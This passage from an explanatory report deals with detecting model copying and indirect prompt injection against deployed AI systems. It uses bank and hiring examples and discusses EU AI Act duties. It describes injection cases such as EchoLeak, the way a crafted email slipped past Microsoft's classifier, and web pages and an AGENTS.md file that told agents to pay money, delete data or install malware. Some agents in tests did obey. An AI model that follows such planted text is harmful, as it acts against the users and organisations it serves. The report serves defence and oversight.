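4. It tests how closely the remaining *n* distances follow a bell curve (a normal distribution), using the Shapiro–Wilk statistic: W = (Σ aᵢd₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (dᵢ − d̄)². Here d₍ᵢ₎ are the distances in ascending order, d̄ is their average, and the aᵢ are fixed weights that depend on *n*.
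5. It raises an alert if *W* is below a limit that the bank has chosen. A value close to 1 means a good fit.

PRADA is based on the assumption that the distances between real customers' photographs form something like a bell curve, because the photographs vary in many small ways. If a copier makes hundreds of images by changing a few originals by the same amount, many of the distances will be almost equal, producing a spike that lowers *W*.

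Juuti and colleagues reported that PRADA detected all earlier copying attacks with no false positives in their own experiments. A bank's customers may send less predictable queries than those used in the experiments, and a customer who scans every document on the same machine might also produce unusual distances between queries.

### Stateful detection

A "stateful" detector stores earlier queries. Chen and colleagues proposed one in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) to catch evasion, not copying. The detector looks for the series of slightly different inputs that an attacker with no inside knowledge of the model has to send.

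It first converts each query *x* into a short list of numbers, E(x), so that similar images have similar numbers. It then finds the *k* stored queries from the same client that are closest to the new one, and calculates their average distance:

D(x) = (1/k) × (‖E(x) − E(x₁)‖ + … + ‖E(x) − E(xₖ)‖)

If D(x) is below a threshold δ, the detector flags the client.

Suppose the bank sets *k* to 3 and δ to 0.3, and the detector converts each photograph into just two numbers. A fraudster with a forged passport has sent three versions of it, which the detector has stored as (4.0, 3.1), (4.2, 3.0) and (4.0, 2.7). His fourth version becomes (4.0, 3.0). Its distances from the others are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so the average is 0.2, which is below δ, and the detector flags him.

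An ordinary customer sends photographs of four different documents. The last photograph is at distances of 3, 4 and 5 from the others, an average of 4, so nothing happens.

A third customer with an old phone photographs her passport four times because the first three pictures are blurred. Her distances are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, which average 0.5. The detector does not flag her at the current threshold, but if the bank raised δ to 0.6 to catch fraudsters who make larger changes, the detector would flag her too.

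*Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on how many attacks a broad class of stateful defenses can catch, and shows how detection trades off against false positives. Designers had usually chosen the detection threshold and the way of comparing images by trial and error.

A stateful detector might catch someone who copies a model using very similar queries, but it would probably miss someone who sends a wide variety of ordinary images. Later research found weaknesses in both kinds of detector. *D-ADD* (2025) and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) acknowledge this and propose new defences.

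### Queries spread over many accounts

Both methods examine one client's history, which is a serious weakness if the client can open more accounts. The detector in the example needs three stored queries before it can check a fourth, and *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) explains the general case of *k* queries. If the fraudster had sent each version of his passport from a different account, the detector would have had no earlier queries from that account to compare it with.

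The accounts in Anthropic's September report differ greatly in how busy they were. The averages below follow from the figures in Infobae.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Almost 3 million | More than 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, over ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Moonshot, over ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

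A limit on each account's volume might have caught Alibaba's accounts, but Moonshot's sent only six requests a day each, fewer than many people send in a morning. Anthropic had to find them by looking for what they had in common. It says it has built tools to detect coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts.

Even that isn't enough if someone copying a model uses several providers. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory says that Chinese companies split their requests among the developers' own services, cloud platforms and resellers so that no single provider sees them all. It therefore recommends that providers compare their records.

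Some copying leaves no suspicious queries. According to Anthropic, laboratories also buy transcripts of other people's conversations with US models from proxy services, which often save them without their users' knowledge. The original requests may have come from students writing essays or programmers fixing bugs, so a model's owner could examine them without finding a copier.

### Heavy users and false alarms

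Some legitimate customers query a model in ways that look like copying. A bank's chatbot sends the same system prompt with every request. A research group might put 50,000 exam questions to a model over a weekend to measure its accuracy. Both produce the volume and repetition that Anthropic describes as signs of copying.

Anthropic announced new defences on 12 October, concentrating on reasoning traces. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests the defences reduced the data copiers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists controls on moving reasoning data between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and bans and usage limits for persistent offenders.

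The company puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even with a rate that low, false alarms could outnumber correct ones if copiers send only a small share of requests. Suppose copiers send one request in every thousand, and the classifier catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would flag 900 from copiers and 999 from everyone else.

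Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that since 24 September, Anthropic has charged customers for some requests that its safeguards block, including legitimate ones blocked by mistake. The charge makes repeated attempts expensive for copiers. Clubic adds that some developers had to change their software to work with the new restrictions. It also notes that the results come from Anthropic's internal evaluations and that the company does not know how long the defences will remain effective.

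The advisory recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. Customers would find this response harder to notice. A research group wrongly flagged as a copier might then publish incorrect results without knowing that the answers had been altered.

### The privacy cost of keeping queries

A detector that compares new queries with old ones has to keep the old ones in some form. For the bank's document model, this means storing photographs of customers' passports or numbers calculated from them. Someone could learn less from the numbers than from the photographs, but may still be able to tell that two customers sent the same document. A thief who broke into the stored data could find far more than in a system that deleted each photograph after use.

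The bank can reduce the risk to customers by deleting queries sooner, but a patient attacker could then avoid detection by waiting between attempts. Storing only every tenth query would also reduce the risk, but it would make a series of queries harder to recognise.

Language model providers face the same problem with more revealing data, since people ask chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers' plans. Some business customers have contracts that bar the provider from keeping any of their prompts. Anthropic, writing about biological research, lists abuse of such contracts among the ways users avoid its controls, and argues that providers need to retain some data to identify misuse. But honest customers have good reasons for choosing these contracts, and banning them would expose those customers' data to catch a few offenders.

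Moonshot's customers were in a worse position because, if Anthropic is right, the questions they typed into Kimi ended up in the logs of an American company they had not chosen to deal with. Some of the questions contained sensitive information, according to The Next Web. The Tribune mentions one inquiry, linked to the Chinese military, about analysing surveillance camera footage. Anthropic could report this only because it had examined the text of people's requests.

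### Why the owner watches and the bank doesn't

The bank's chatbot runs on OpenAI's model. If someone copied that model through the bank's website, the bank would pay for the queries, but OpenAI would lose the business advantage. The bank might notice the cost and limit each visitor's queries. It has little reason to pay an analyst to work out whether a visitor was training a competing model.

The bank could not detect copying well anyway, because it sees only the requests that pass through its own chatbot, which might be a few hundred out of the millions in a copying campaign. A developer such as Anthropic can compare thousands of accounts and trace a payment card or network address from one to another. It also decides what to record and whom to ban, although it may need help from a cloud platform when customers use its model there.

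Google says that copying does not usually put ordinary users at risk, because it doesn't threaten the confidentiality, availability or integrity of AI services. Anthropic argues that copying does put the public at risk, because a copied model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards against uses such as developing biological weapons. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios similarly warned in an April memo that foreign copiers could deliberately remove security measures. But that harm would affect society as a whole, so it gives an individual customer of the model little reason to monitor for copying.

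Anthropic says it gave up revenue to prevent copying by turning away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic from copiers. It presumably expects to lose more from the copies than it earns from the queries. It may also want to support its case for export controls, and the two motives are hard to separate.

A bank that trains its own fraud or loan model is in the developer's position on a smaller scale, because it owns the model, holds the logs and would bear the loss if someone copied it. TechBriefly reports that John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, expects copiers to turn to smaller companies' custom models. Whether monitoring is worth the cost depends on how valuable the model would be to someone else. Criminals could use a private copy of a fraud model to test their transactions, but a model that predicts how many customers will visit one branch is of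 little use to anyone outside the bank.

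## Instructions hidden in web pages and documents

The bank has good reason to worry about indirect prompt injection, but little reason to look for people copying the model behind its chatbot. If a planted instruction makes the chatbot reveal a customer's balance or freeze the wrong card, the bank and its customers suffer, not the company that built the model. The attacker only has to write something that the model will later read, which he can do without a stolen key or an account with the bank.

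### Why a language model can't keep data and instructions apart

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C calls it dangerous to compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an attack on websites that is nearly 30 years old. People who have worked in web security often assume that one is a new version of the other. But prompt injection may never have a dependable cure like the one for SQL injection.

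SQL is a language that programs use to give commands to databases. Suppose the bank's website lets a customer search her messages by subject, and inserts whatever she types into this command:

SELECT message FROM inbox WHERE customer = 1041 AND subject = '…'

If she types "mortgage", the database returns her messages about her mortgage. An attacker instead types a quotation mark, which ends the subject early, and then his own SQL. Nothing marks this SQL as a visitor's input, so the database runs it and may return everybody's messages.

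A parameterised query prevents this attack. The website sends the database the command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills in the blank, so it can only compare the visitor's text with the subjects of messages, and nothing an attacker types can change the command.

A language model's prompt has no such blank. The bank's standing instructions, the customer's question and any document she uploads become one sequence of tokens, x₁ to xₜ, and the model calculates how likely each possible next token is:

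P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The document's tokens enter this calculation in the same way as the bank's instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritise the bank's instructions, or put labels around the document to mark it as data. David C recommends such measures because they make attacks harder. But they only lower the chance that each attempt works, so an attacker can keep rewording his text until the model follows it.

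David C suggests thinking of the model as a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its special powers for someone who lacks them. Programmers can usually fix this flaw in ordinary software, but a language model is "inherently confusable". An organisation therefore has to plan for the attacks that get through, and if it cannot accept that risk, it may have to do the job without a language model.

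### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that an indirect injection could defeat the protections of a major commercial product. Copilot is an assistant for programs such as Word and Outlook, and can search a user's email. Aim Security found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2025). It became public that June as CVE-2025-32711, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

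SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* describes how the attack would have worked. The attacker sends an employee an email that appears to be about an everyday subject, such as taking leave. The employee doesn't have to open it. When she later asks Copilot about leave, Copilot finds the email and follows the instructions in it to collect private information and send it to the attacker's server. The information could come from her earlier chats with Copilot, and Aim Security said the attack could pick out the most sensitive data in the text Copilot was working with.

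Microsoft already had a classifier to catch injections, but the email got past it because it was written as a message to the employee and never mentioned Copilot or AI. The attack also got around measures meant to stop data from leaving, including the removal of certain links and images.

The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw maliciously. Microsoft said that attackers had not accessed users' data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Microsoft runs the service, so outsiders largely have to rely on its account. It fixed the flaw on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything.

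Microsoft therefore had a detector running before anyone is known to have stolen data from Copilot in this way. The detector also failed against researchers who had studied how to avoid it, much as Cylance's malware classifier did in 2019.

### Two scans of the public web

EchoLeak was the work of researchers. To see what others were doing, Google searched the public web for planted instructions and published the results in April 2026. It used Common Crawl, which archives 2 to 3 billion web pages each month, including blogs, forums and comments but not most social media.

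Google narrowed the pages down in three steps. It first searched for well-known phrases, such as those that tell a model to ignore its instructions. It then used its Gemini model to assess the intent of each suspicious passage and whether it fit the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

Many of the injections were pranks, such as an invisible instruction to change the AI's tone. Some website owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, some wanted their business recommended above others, and some wanted to keep AI agents away. One injection was meant to send AI visitors to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data. It also found a number of pages with commands to delete the user's files, but considered these commands unlikely to work. It found no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

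Google repeated the scan on several snapshots and found 32 per cent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. It did not publish the number of cases, so the increase is hard to interpret. A rise from 25 to 33 could easily be chance, but a rise from 2,500 to 3,300 would be more convincing, unless one person had copied the same text onto hundreds of pages. The snapshots also vary in size, and Google did not say whether it adjusted for this.

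Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl snapshot for 3,963 suspicious phrases, and added results from Censys and Shodan. They reviewed the 31,206 matches and confirmed 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, 9,676 pages contained an injection, or about eight in every million.

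They sorted the injections by purpose. One injection can have several purposes, so the numbers add up to more than 15,387.

| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Spoil the AI's output, usually with nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop AI from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Replace the AI's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 |
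| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The most common injection was a request for random numbers. Four fifths of the injections were in content that the site's operator had published, and about 87 per cent were invisible to human visitors. Most of this activity looks like a dispute between website owners and the companies that collect their pages, and very little of it looks like theft. About two thirds of the affected Common Crawl pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier already contained an injection at that time.

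Both scans could find only the kinds of wording they searched for. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 per cent of the injections are meant to replace the model's task outright, but that figure is partly a result of searching for such wording. Such searches would probably have missed the EchoLeak email, which seemed to address a human reader. The researchers call their count a lower bound.

### How often models obeyed

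Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They took 100 different injections from the web and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four forms: plain text, HTML (the code of the page), the server's complete response, and a snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. The researchers checked all 5,200 answers by hand.

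The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6 per cent. The highest rate was 8 per cent, for small models that received plain text. Across all models, the rate was 3.9 per cent for plain text, 1.1 per cent each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2 per cent for the complete response. Converting a page to plain text removes the signs that a passage was hidden, so the injection looks like part of the article. About a quarter of the runs with complete responses ended in an error, usually because the page was too long for the model, so the low rate for those runs is less reassuring than it seems.

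In six runs the model recognised the injection and still obeyed it, for example by warning about the page and then following its instruction to switch to German. A warning in a model's answer is therefore useful to record but doesn't prove that the attack failed.

These percentages do not measure harm. Many of the injections were requests for a story or random numbers, and a model that only writes summaries cannot do much damage. The rate could be higher or lower for an agent with a different task. Even a low rate could be enough for an attacker whose page many AI systems visit. If each visit had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of success, the rate for the commercial models in the study, 10,000 visits would produce about 60 successful attacks.

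### Cases that security companies have observed

*Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) describes twelve cases that Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, detected on the web. The table shows some of them.

| Where the text was | What it asked an AI to do | Unit 42's severity rating |
|---|---|---|
| A scam advertisement for military glasses | Approve the advertisement | High |
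| A site imitating a betting company | Recommend it as the official site | High |
| A blog selling running shoes | Buy a pair | High |
| Two related websites | Send $5,000 through PayPal | High |
| A personal website | Rate the owner "extremely qualified" for a job | Medium |
| A spa's website | Write only positive reviews | Medium |
| An essay about accessibility settings | Print the word "cabbage" five million times | Low |
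| A small website | Delete its database | Critical |

The scam advertisement was the most elaborate. Its author put 24 versions of the injection in the page, hidden or disguised in different ways, apparently hoping that one would get past any filter the reviewing system used. Unit 42 called it the first reported attempt to deceive an AI system that reviews advertisements. It knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working against a system in use.

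The ratings are based on what an injection would do if it worked, regardless of how likely that is. A one-line request to delete a database therefore gets the highest rating, although few agents that read web pages would be able to do it. Unit 42 says that attackers are using indirect injection as a weapon, but in its own figures their most common aim is nonsense output, at 28.6 per cent, compared with 14.2 per cent for data destruction and 9.5 per cent for getting past content moderation.

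In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported on two campaigns that the security company Zscaler had found. In one, attackers created a fake page of software documentation with instructions for coding agents to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error and details of how to pay in cryptocurrency. They pushed the page up the search results so that agents would be more likely to find it. Zscaler had its own agent visit the page using 26 different models, and four made the payment.

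The other page imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Two models judged it genuine when they had nothing to compare it with, but none did when Zscaler also supplied the real site. An agent's mistakes may therefore depend on what else its developer lets it consult.

The security company Forcepoint found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal transaction, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Forcepoint also found the same wording on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

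The case closest to a real victim comes from a company called Forever Security, which says it found a malicious file called AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder. Programmers use files with this name to give standing instructions to coding agents. This one looked like engineering notes but contained instructions to install malware and send out session tokens, which can let a thief into an account without a password. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage, and reproduced it with two widely used agents, Codex and Claude Code. The researchers didn't know how the file got there, but assumed a browser had saved it from a compromised website.

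Google, Unit 42 and the others show that people plant instructions, and the tests show that some models obey them, but none of these reports describes a confirmed loss, such as stolen money or data. Some victims may not know what happened, because an agent that recommends the wrong supplier leaves no evidence as obvious as the bill a thief runs up with a stolen key. The security companies all sell protection, so they would probably have publicised a large loss if they had been free to.

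### What each kind of detector misses

An organisation can look for injections in what the model reads, in what it writes, or in what it does.

An input classifier is a guardrail that scores how closely each document resembles an injection, and blocks the document or raises an alert if the score is above a threshold. This is the only one of the three methods that can stop an attack before the model has read it, but it depends on recognising the text. A simple filter for known phrases would catch most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found, because 54 templates account for 95 per cent of them. An attacker can avoid such a filter by rewording the injection, so David C advises against relying on one.

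Attackers can also disguise the words. Unit 42 saw text with invisible characters between the letters, letters from other alphabets that look the same as Latin ones, and commands split across several parts of a page. In one case, a script assembled the injection only after the page had loaded, with a delay to outlast an early scan. The classifier had then approved a page different from the one an agent would read. To reduce this risk, the bank should check the exact text it gives to the model. It should also check the original page, because converting it to plain text removes evidence that a passage was hidden.

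Some injections contain no suspicious command. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) tests attacks that tamper with an agent's task instead of telling it to ignore its instructions, and finds that defences do not address some forms of influence. For instance, a false statement in a supplier's document could change an agent's decision, and a classifier trained to detect commands might not flag it.

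An output check examines the model's answer before it reaches the user or another system. It can look for passwords, account numbers, or links to unfamiliar addresses that might carry data to an attacker. The check can work however the attacker worded the injection, as long as the answer contains something recognisable. But the answers in many of Unit 42's cases would look normal. "Approved" is an ordinary answer from a system that reviews advertisements, and a favourable review of a spa is suspicious only to a reader who knows that the model ignored the complaints.

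Logs of an agent's actions record which tools it used, the details of each call, and whether the call succeeded. Rules can then flag actions that don't fit the task, such as a payment by an agent that was supposed to summarise a report. David C recommends logging enough to recognise suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes. David C also suggests watching for failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need several attempts to get an injection right.

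This method misses harmful actions that are part of the agent's usual work. A $3 payment for a software licence would not stand out if the agent bought licences every week. An alert may come too late to recover the money, unless the system holds unusual actions until someone approves them. The victim's logs also leave out any practice attempts the attacker made using their own account.

### Five thousand false alarms a day

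Input classifiers are also hard to use because injections are rare. Suppose the bank's systems read a million documents a day, including emails, uploaded letters and web pages, and ten of them are malicious. The bank buys a classifier that catches 95 per cent of malicious documents and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others.

On an average day, the detector catches 9.5 of the ten documents that contain hidden instructions. It also flags 0.5 per cent of the 999,990 harmless documents, or about 5,000, so only one alarm in 527 is real. If an analyst needs two minutes for each alarm, the bank needs 21 people working eight-hour shifts to check them all, and those people will soon expect every alarm to be false.

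The general formula for the share of alarms that are true is

share = t × p / (t × p + f × (1 − p))

where *p* is the proportion of documents that are malicious, *t* is the proportion of those that the classifier catches, and *f* is the false positive rate. Half the alarms are true when false and true alarms are equally common:

f = t × p / (1 − p) = 9.5 / 999,990 ≈ 0.0000095

This rate is about one harmless document in 100,000, and the classifier's actual rate is more than 500 times higher. The next table shows the results for rates between these two, assuming the classifier still catches 95 per cent of attacks.

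| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5,000 | 1 in 527 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About half |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9 in 10 |

The bank could move down the table by raising the threshold so that the classifier flags fewer harmless documents, but the classifier would then miss more malicious ones. The bank would also struggle to check a vendor's claim that its classifier flags only one in 100,000 harmless documents. Even if the classifier flagged none of 300,000 harmless test documents, the bank could be only about 95 per cent confident that the true rate was that low.

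Ten in a million is an invented figure, but it is close to the eight pages in a million that Khodayari and colleagues found in Common Crawl. Most of those were pranks or attempts to keep AI away, so malicious pages are rarer still. The rate in the bank's own post may be different, because criminals choose whom to write to.

Google had the same problem in its scan. A simple search for suspicious phrases mostly turned up harmless pages, many of them research papers, educational posts and security articles that quoted injections to explain them. In the Common Crawl part of Khodayari and colleagues' study, 57 per cent of the matches were not injections. Unit 42's article, which a bank's security team might email to the whole department, would be difficult for any classifier because it describes a dozen attacks and also contains a note telling AI agents how to treat the page.

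Google handled this by using several filters in a row, and the bank could do the same. Suppose a slower, more thorough model checks the first classifier's alarms, dismissing 99 per cent of the false ones and keeping 90 per cent of the true ones. About 50 false alarms and eight or nine true ones would remain each day, which one analyst could manage. This assumes that the second model can correctly classify the documents that the first misclassified. If both often misclassify articles about security, the second will dismiss fewer false alarms. Google also had weeks to check its results, whereas a bank customer who uploads a letter expects an answer in seconds.

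The bank could instead raise an alarm only if the agent does something unusual after reading a flagged document. If that happens with one in every 1,000 harmless documents that are flagged, the 5,000 false alarms fall to five. But the bank would no longer hear about most failed injections, so it would lose the early warning that David C hopes to get from an attacker's first attempts.

### Watching agents or limiting them

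One response to this evidence is to start monitoring now, before losses become common, so that organisations at least have logs to find out what happened. Forcepoint notes that an AI that can only summarise pages is a low risk, while one that can send emails, run commands or make payments is a valuable target. Google expects attacks to become more frequent and sophisticated, because AI systems can do more for an attacker who controls them and because attackers can use their own AI agents to reduce the work.

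The history of SQL injection is a reason to act early. According to David C, those attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already depended on SQL but few had protected themselves. Safer habits developed only after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now adding language models to most of their software, and a similar series of breaches could follow.

The other response is to restrict what agents can do, because detection is unreliable and may stay that way. Willison warns against any system that combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send information out. EchoLeak needed all three. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft however cleverly the attacker writes, and it produces no false alarms.

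David C quotes a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. Suppose a customer uploads a letter from her landlord and asks the bank's chatbot to explain it. The landlord has no right to look up her balance or freeze her card, so the chatbot should not be able to do either while it works with the letter. If the letter contains a hidden instruction to freeze the card, the card system rejects the chatbot's request.

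Forbidding a bank's chatbot to make payments after it reads an untrusted document makes it less useful. A customer might want it to read a letter about her rent and then pay it. The bank could let the chatbot prepare the payment and ask her to confirm it, although people who confirm many payments may stop reading the details. Restrictions help even less when the model's whole job is to judge untrusted text. A system that reviews advertisements can do harm without any tools, because the attacker wants its approval. The owner of such a system has to check a sample of its decisions.

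The case for limits is stronger for actions that the bank could not undo or afford. A classifier that catches 95 per cent of attacks still misses one in 20, and an attacker can try again. David C likewise puts more weight on fixed rules that constrain the system's actions than on attempts to keep malicious text away from the model. Monitoring is then most useful for checking the actions the agent can still take, and for detecting when somebody has given it more permissions than intended.

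Limiting what the chatbot can do also makes monitoring easier. If it tries to freeze a card while explaining a landlord's letter, and the card system refuses, the bank has a short, specific record of something that should hardly ever happen. That is stronger evidence of an attack than an email that resembles an injection, which is weak evidence, as the 5,000 false alarms show. An analyst can use the record to find the letter and search for other customers who received it.

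## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged, monitored and reported

A company that has never seen an attack on its models may still monitor them if the law requires it. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, includes duties to keep logs, monitor systems and report incidents, although most do not apply yet. These duties mainly concern "high-risk" AI systems and the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind well-known chatbots. High-risk uses include recruitment, education, essential services and law enforcement, according to the law firm White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

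The bank's chatbot is probably not high-risk. The bank has to tell customers that they are talking to an AI, but the Act's logging and monitoring duties don't apply to the chatbot. They would apply to the bank's loan model, because the Act lists credit assessment as a high-risk use. The duties therefore apply to some models that outsiders can hardly reach, but not to many of the public chatbots that attract jailbreaks.

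### Who owes each duty

The Act distinguishes between the "provider", which develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name, and the "deployer", which uses it. If a supermarket chain buys a tool that reads CVs and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100, the software company that made the tool is the provider and the supermarket chain is the deployer.

| Article | Who owes the duty | What the duty is |
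|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 15 | Provider | Make the system accurate, robust and secure |
| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system in use, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data about the system after sale |
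| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents |

A company that breaches these duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

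### Logs of a CV-screening tool

Article 12, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, requires logs that help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, monitor it after sale, and monitor its operation in use. None of these purposes mentions attackers. The article sets minimum log contents, such as the start and end of each use, only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. The maker of a CV-screening tool therefore has to work out for itself which events are relevant.

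The choice of what to log determines whether anyone can trace an attack. Suppose an applicant adds a line of white text to her CV that tells the screening tool to rate her as outstanding. If the log contains only an applicant number, a time and a score, the result will look like an ordinary high score. An investigator would need the text that the tool extracted from the CV, and preferably the original file, which would show that the line was invisible. Both contain personal data, and EU data protection law limits how long companies can keep them.

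Articles 19 and 26 require both companies to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise, and for longer if the system's purpose calls for it. If the tool runs on the software company's servers, the supermarket may hold little more than a record of which recruiter opened which score, so its contract should give it access to the rest.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that typical system logs fall short of Article 12 when people and AI make decisions together, because many failures come from how people delegate and oversee the work. For the supermarket, this would mean recording whether a recruiter read a CV or just accepted its score. After an attack, this record would also help show which of the manipulated scores influenced a decision.

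### Protection against attackers

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies (paragraph 4), and to be resilient to unauthorised outsiders who exploit their weaknesses to change their use, outputs or performance (paragraph 5). The full text in the European Commission's *Article 15* requires measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on AI-specific weaknesses, but only "where appropriate".

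The paragraph lists data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion and "confidentiality attacks", which probably include model copying. It does not list prompt injection, but the white text in the CV fits the Act's description of evasion as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". It does not list stolen access either, although the general requirement about unauthorised outsiders may cover it.

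The law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *AI contracts* that the security measures must be appropriate to the risks and circumstances. A provider could reasonably do less for a tool that only trained staff can reach than for one that accepts files from the public. The CV-screening tool accepts files from job applicants, who have an obvious reason to manipulate it.

Some providers will be able to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements through the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers software and connected devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, treats a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's conditions as meeting the Article 15 requirements. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to record and monitor relevant internal activity, such as access to data, and to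 let users opt out.

### Monitoring by the employer and the maker

Article 26 requires the supermarket to monitor the tool "on the basis of the instructions for use" and pass relevant information to the software company. If the supermarket has reason to think that the tool presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the software company and the authorities. The software company's instructions therefore largely determine what the supermarket has to look for. It has to compare the scores of men and women every month if the instructions require it, but it has to look for hidden text only if the instructions mention it or if it has another reason to suspect a problem.

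A monthly comparison of scores would probably miss the hidden text. Suppose 400 people apply and their average score is 60. Three of them use hidden text, which raises their scores from 50 to 95. The average goes up by 3 × 45 / 400, or about a third of a point. But if the supermarket interviews only the ten highest-scoring applicants, those three could fill three of the places.

The software company has a better chance of catching them. Article 72 requires it to collect and analyse data on the tool's performance throughout the tool's life, from its customers or other sources. If the same hidden sentence turns up in CVs sent to twenty employers, each employer might see it once and ignore it, while the software company could see all twenty. The Act does not specifically require the company to compare CVs across employers. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, lists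 drift detection as a way to monitor a tool after sale. Drift detection checks whether a model's data has changed, and is ordinary performance monitoring.

The software company also needs a written monitoring plan. The Commission was going to impose a standard template, but the Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. Providers of CV-screening tools will then have three months before their duties begin.

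### Which attacks the companies would have to report

Under Article 73, the software company has to report "serious incidents" to the authorities of the country where they occurred. The Act defines these as incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of four consequences:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
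- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The company usually has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, but only ten days if someone has died and two if the incident affects critical infrastructure. If the supermarket discovers the incident, it has to tell the software company immediately, and then the authorities.

If three applicants tricked a hiring tool into giving them interviews, that would probably not count as a serious incident under the Act. Poisoning the tool's training data so that it rejected women would count, because the result would be illegal discrimination. Because the definition depends on harm, companies don't have to report most failed attacks. They also have nothing to report if they never notice an attack, so the reporting duty alone gives them little reason to look for one.

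The Commission consulted on draft guidance for these reports in September 2025, but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reviewed the Act's progress after the Omnibus. The Omnibus also changed where some reports go. For example, a company that makes both a general-purpose model and a CV-screening tool that runs on it will report to the Commission's AI Office instead of national authorities.

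### Could performance monitoring be enough?

The wording of the Act gives some support to both answers.

| Article | Wording that suggests a duty to detect attacks | Wording that suggests performance monitoring is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Logs must help identify risks, which an attack could create | None of the purposes mentions attacks |
| 15 | Measures to "detect" and "respond to" attacks | "Where appropriate" |
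| 26 | The deployer must act if it has reason to suspect a risk | Monitoring follows the instructions for use |
| 72 | The data must show whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, including Article 15 | The provider collects data on "performance" |

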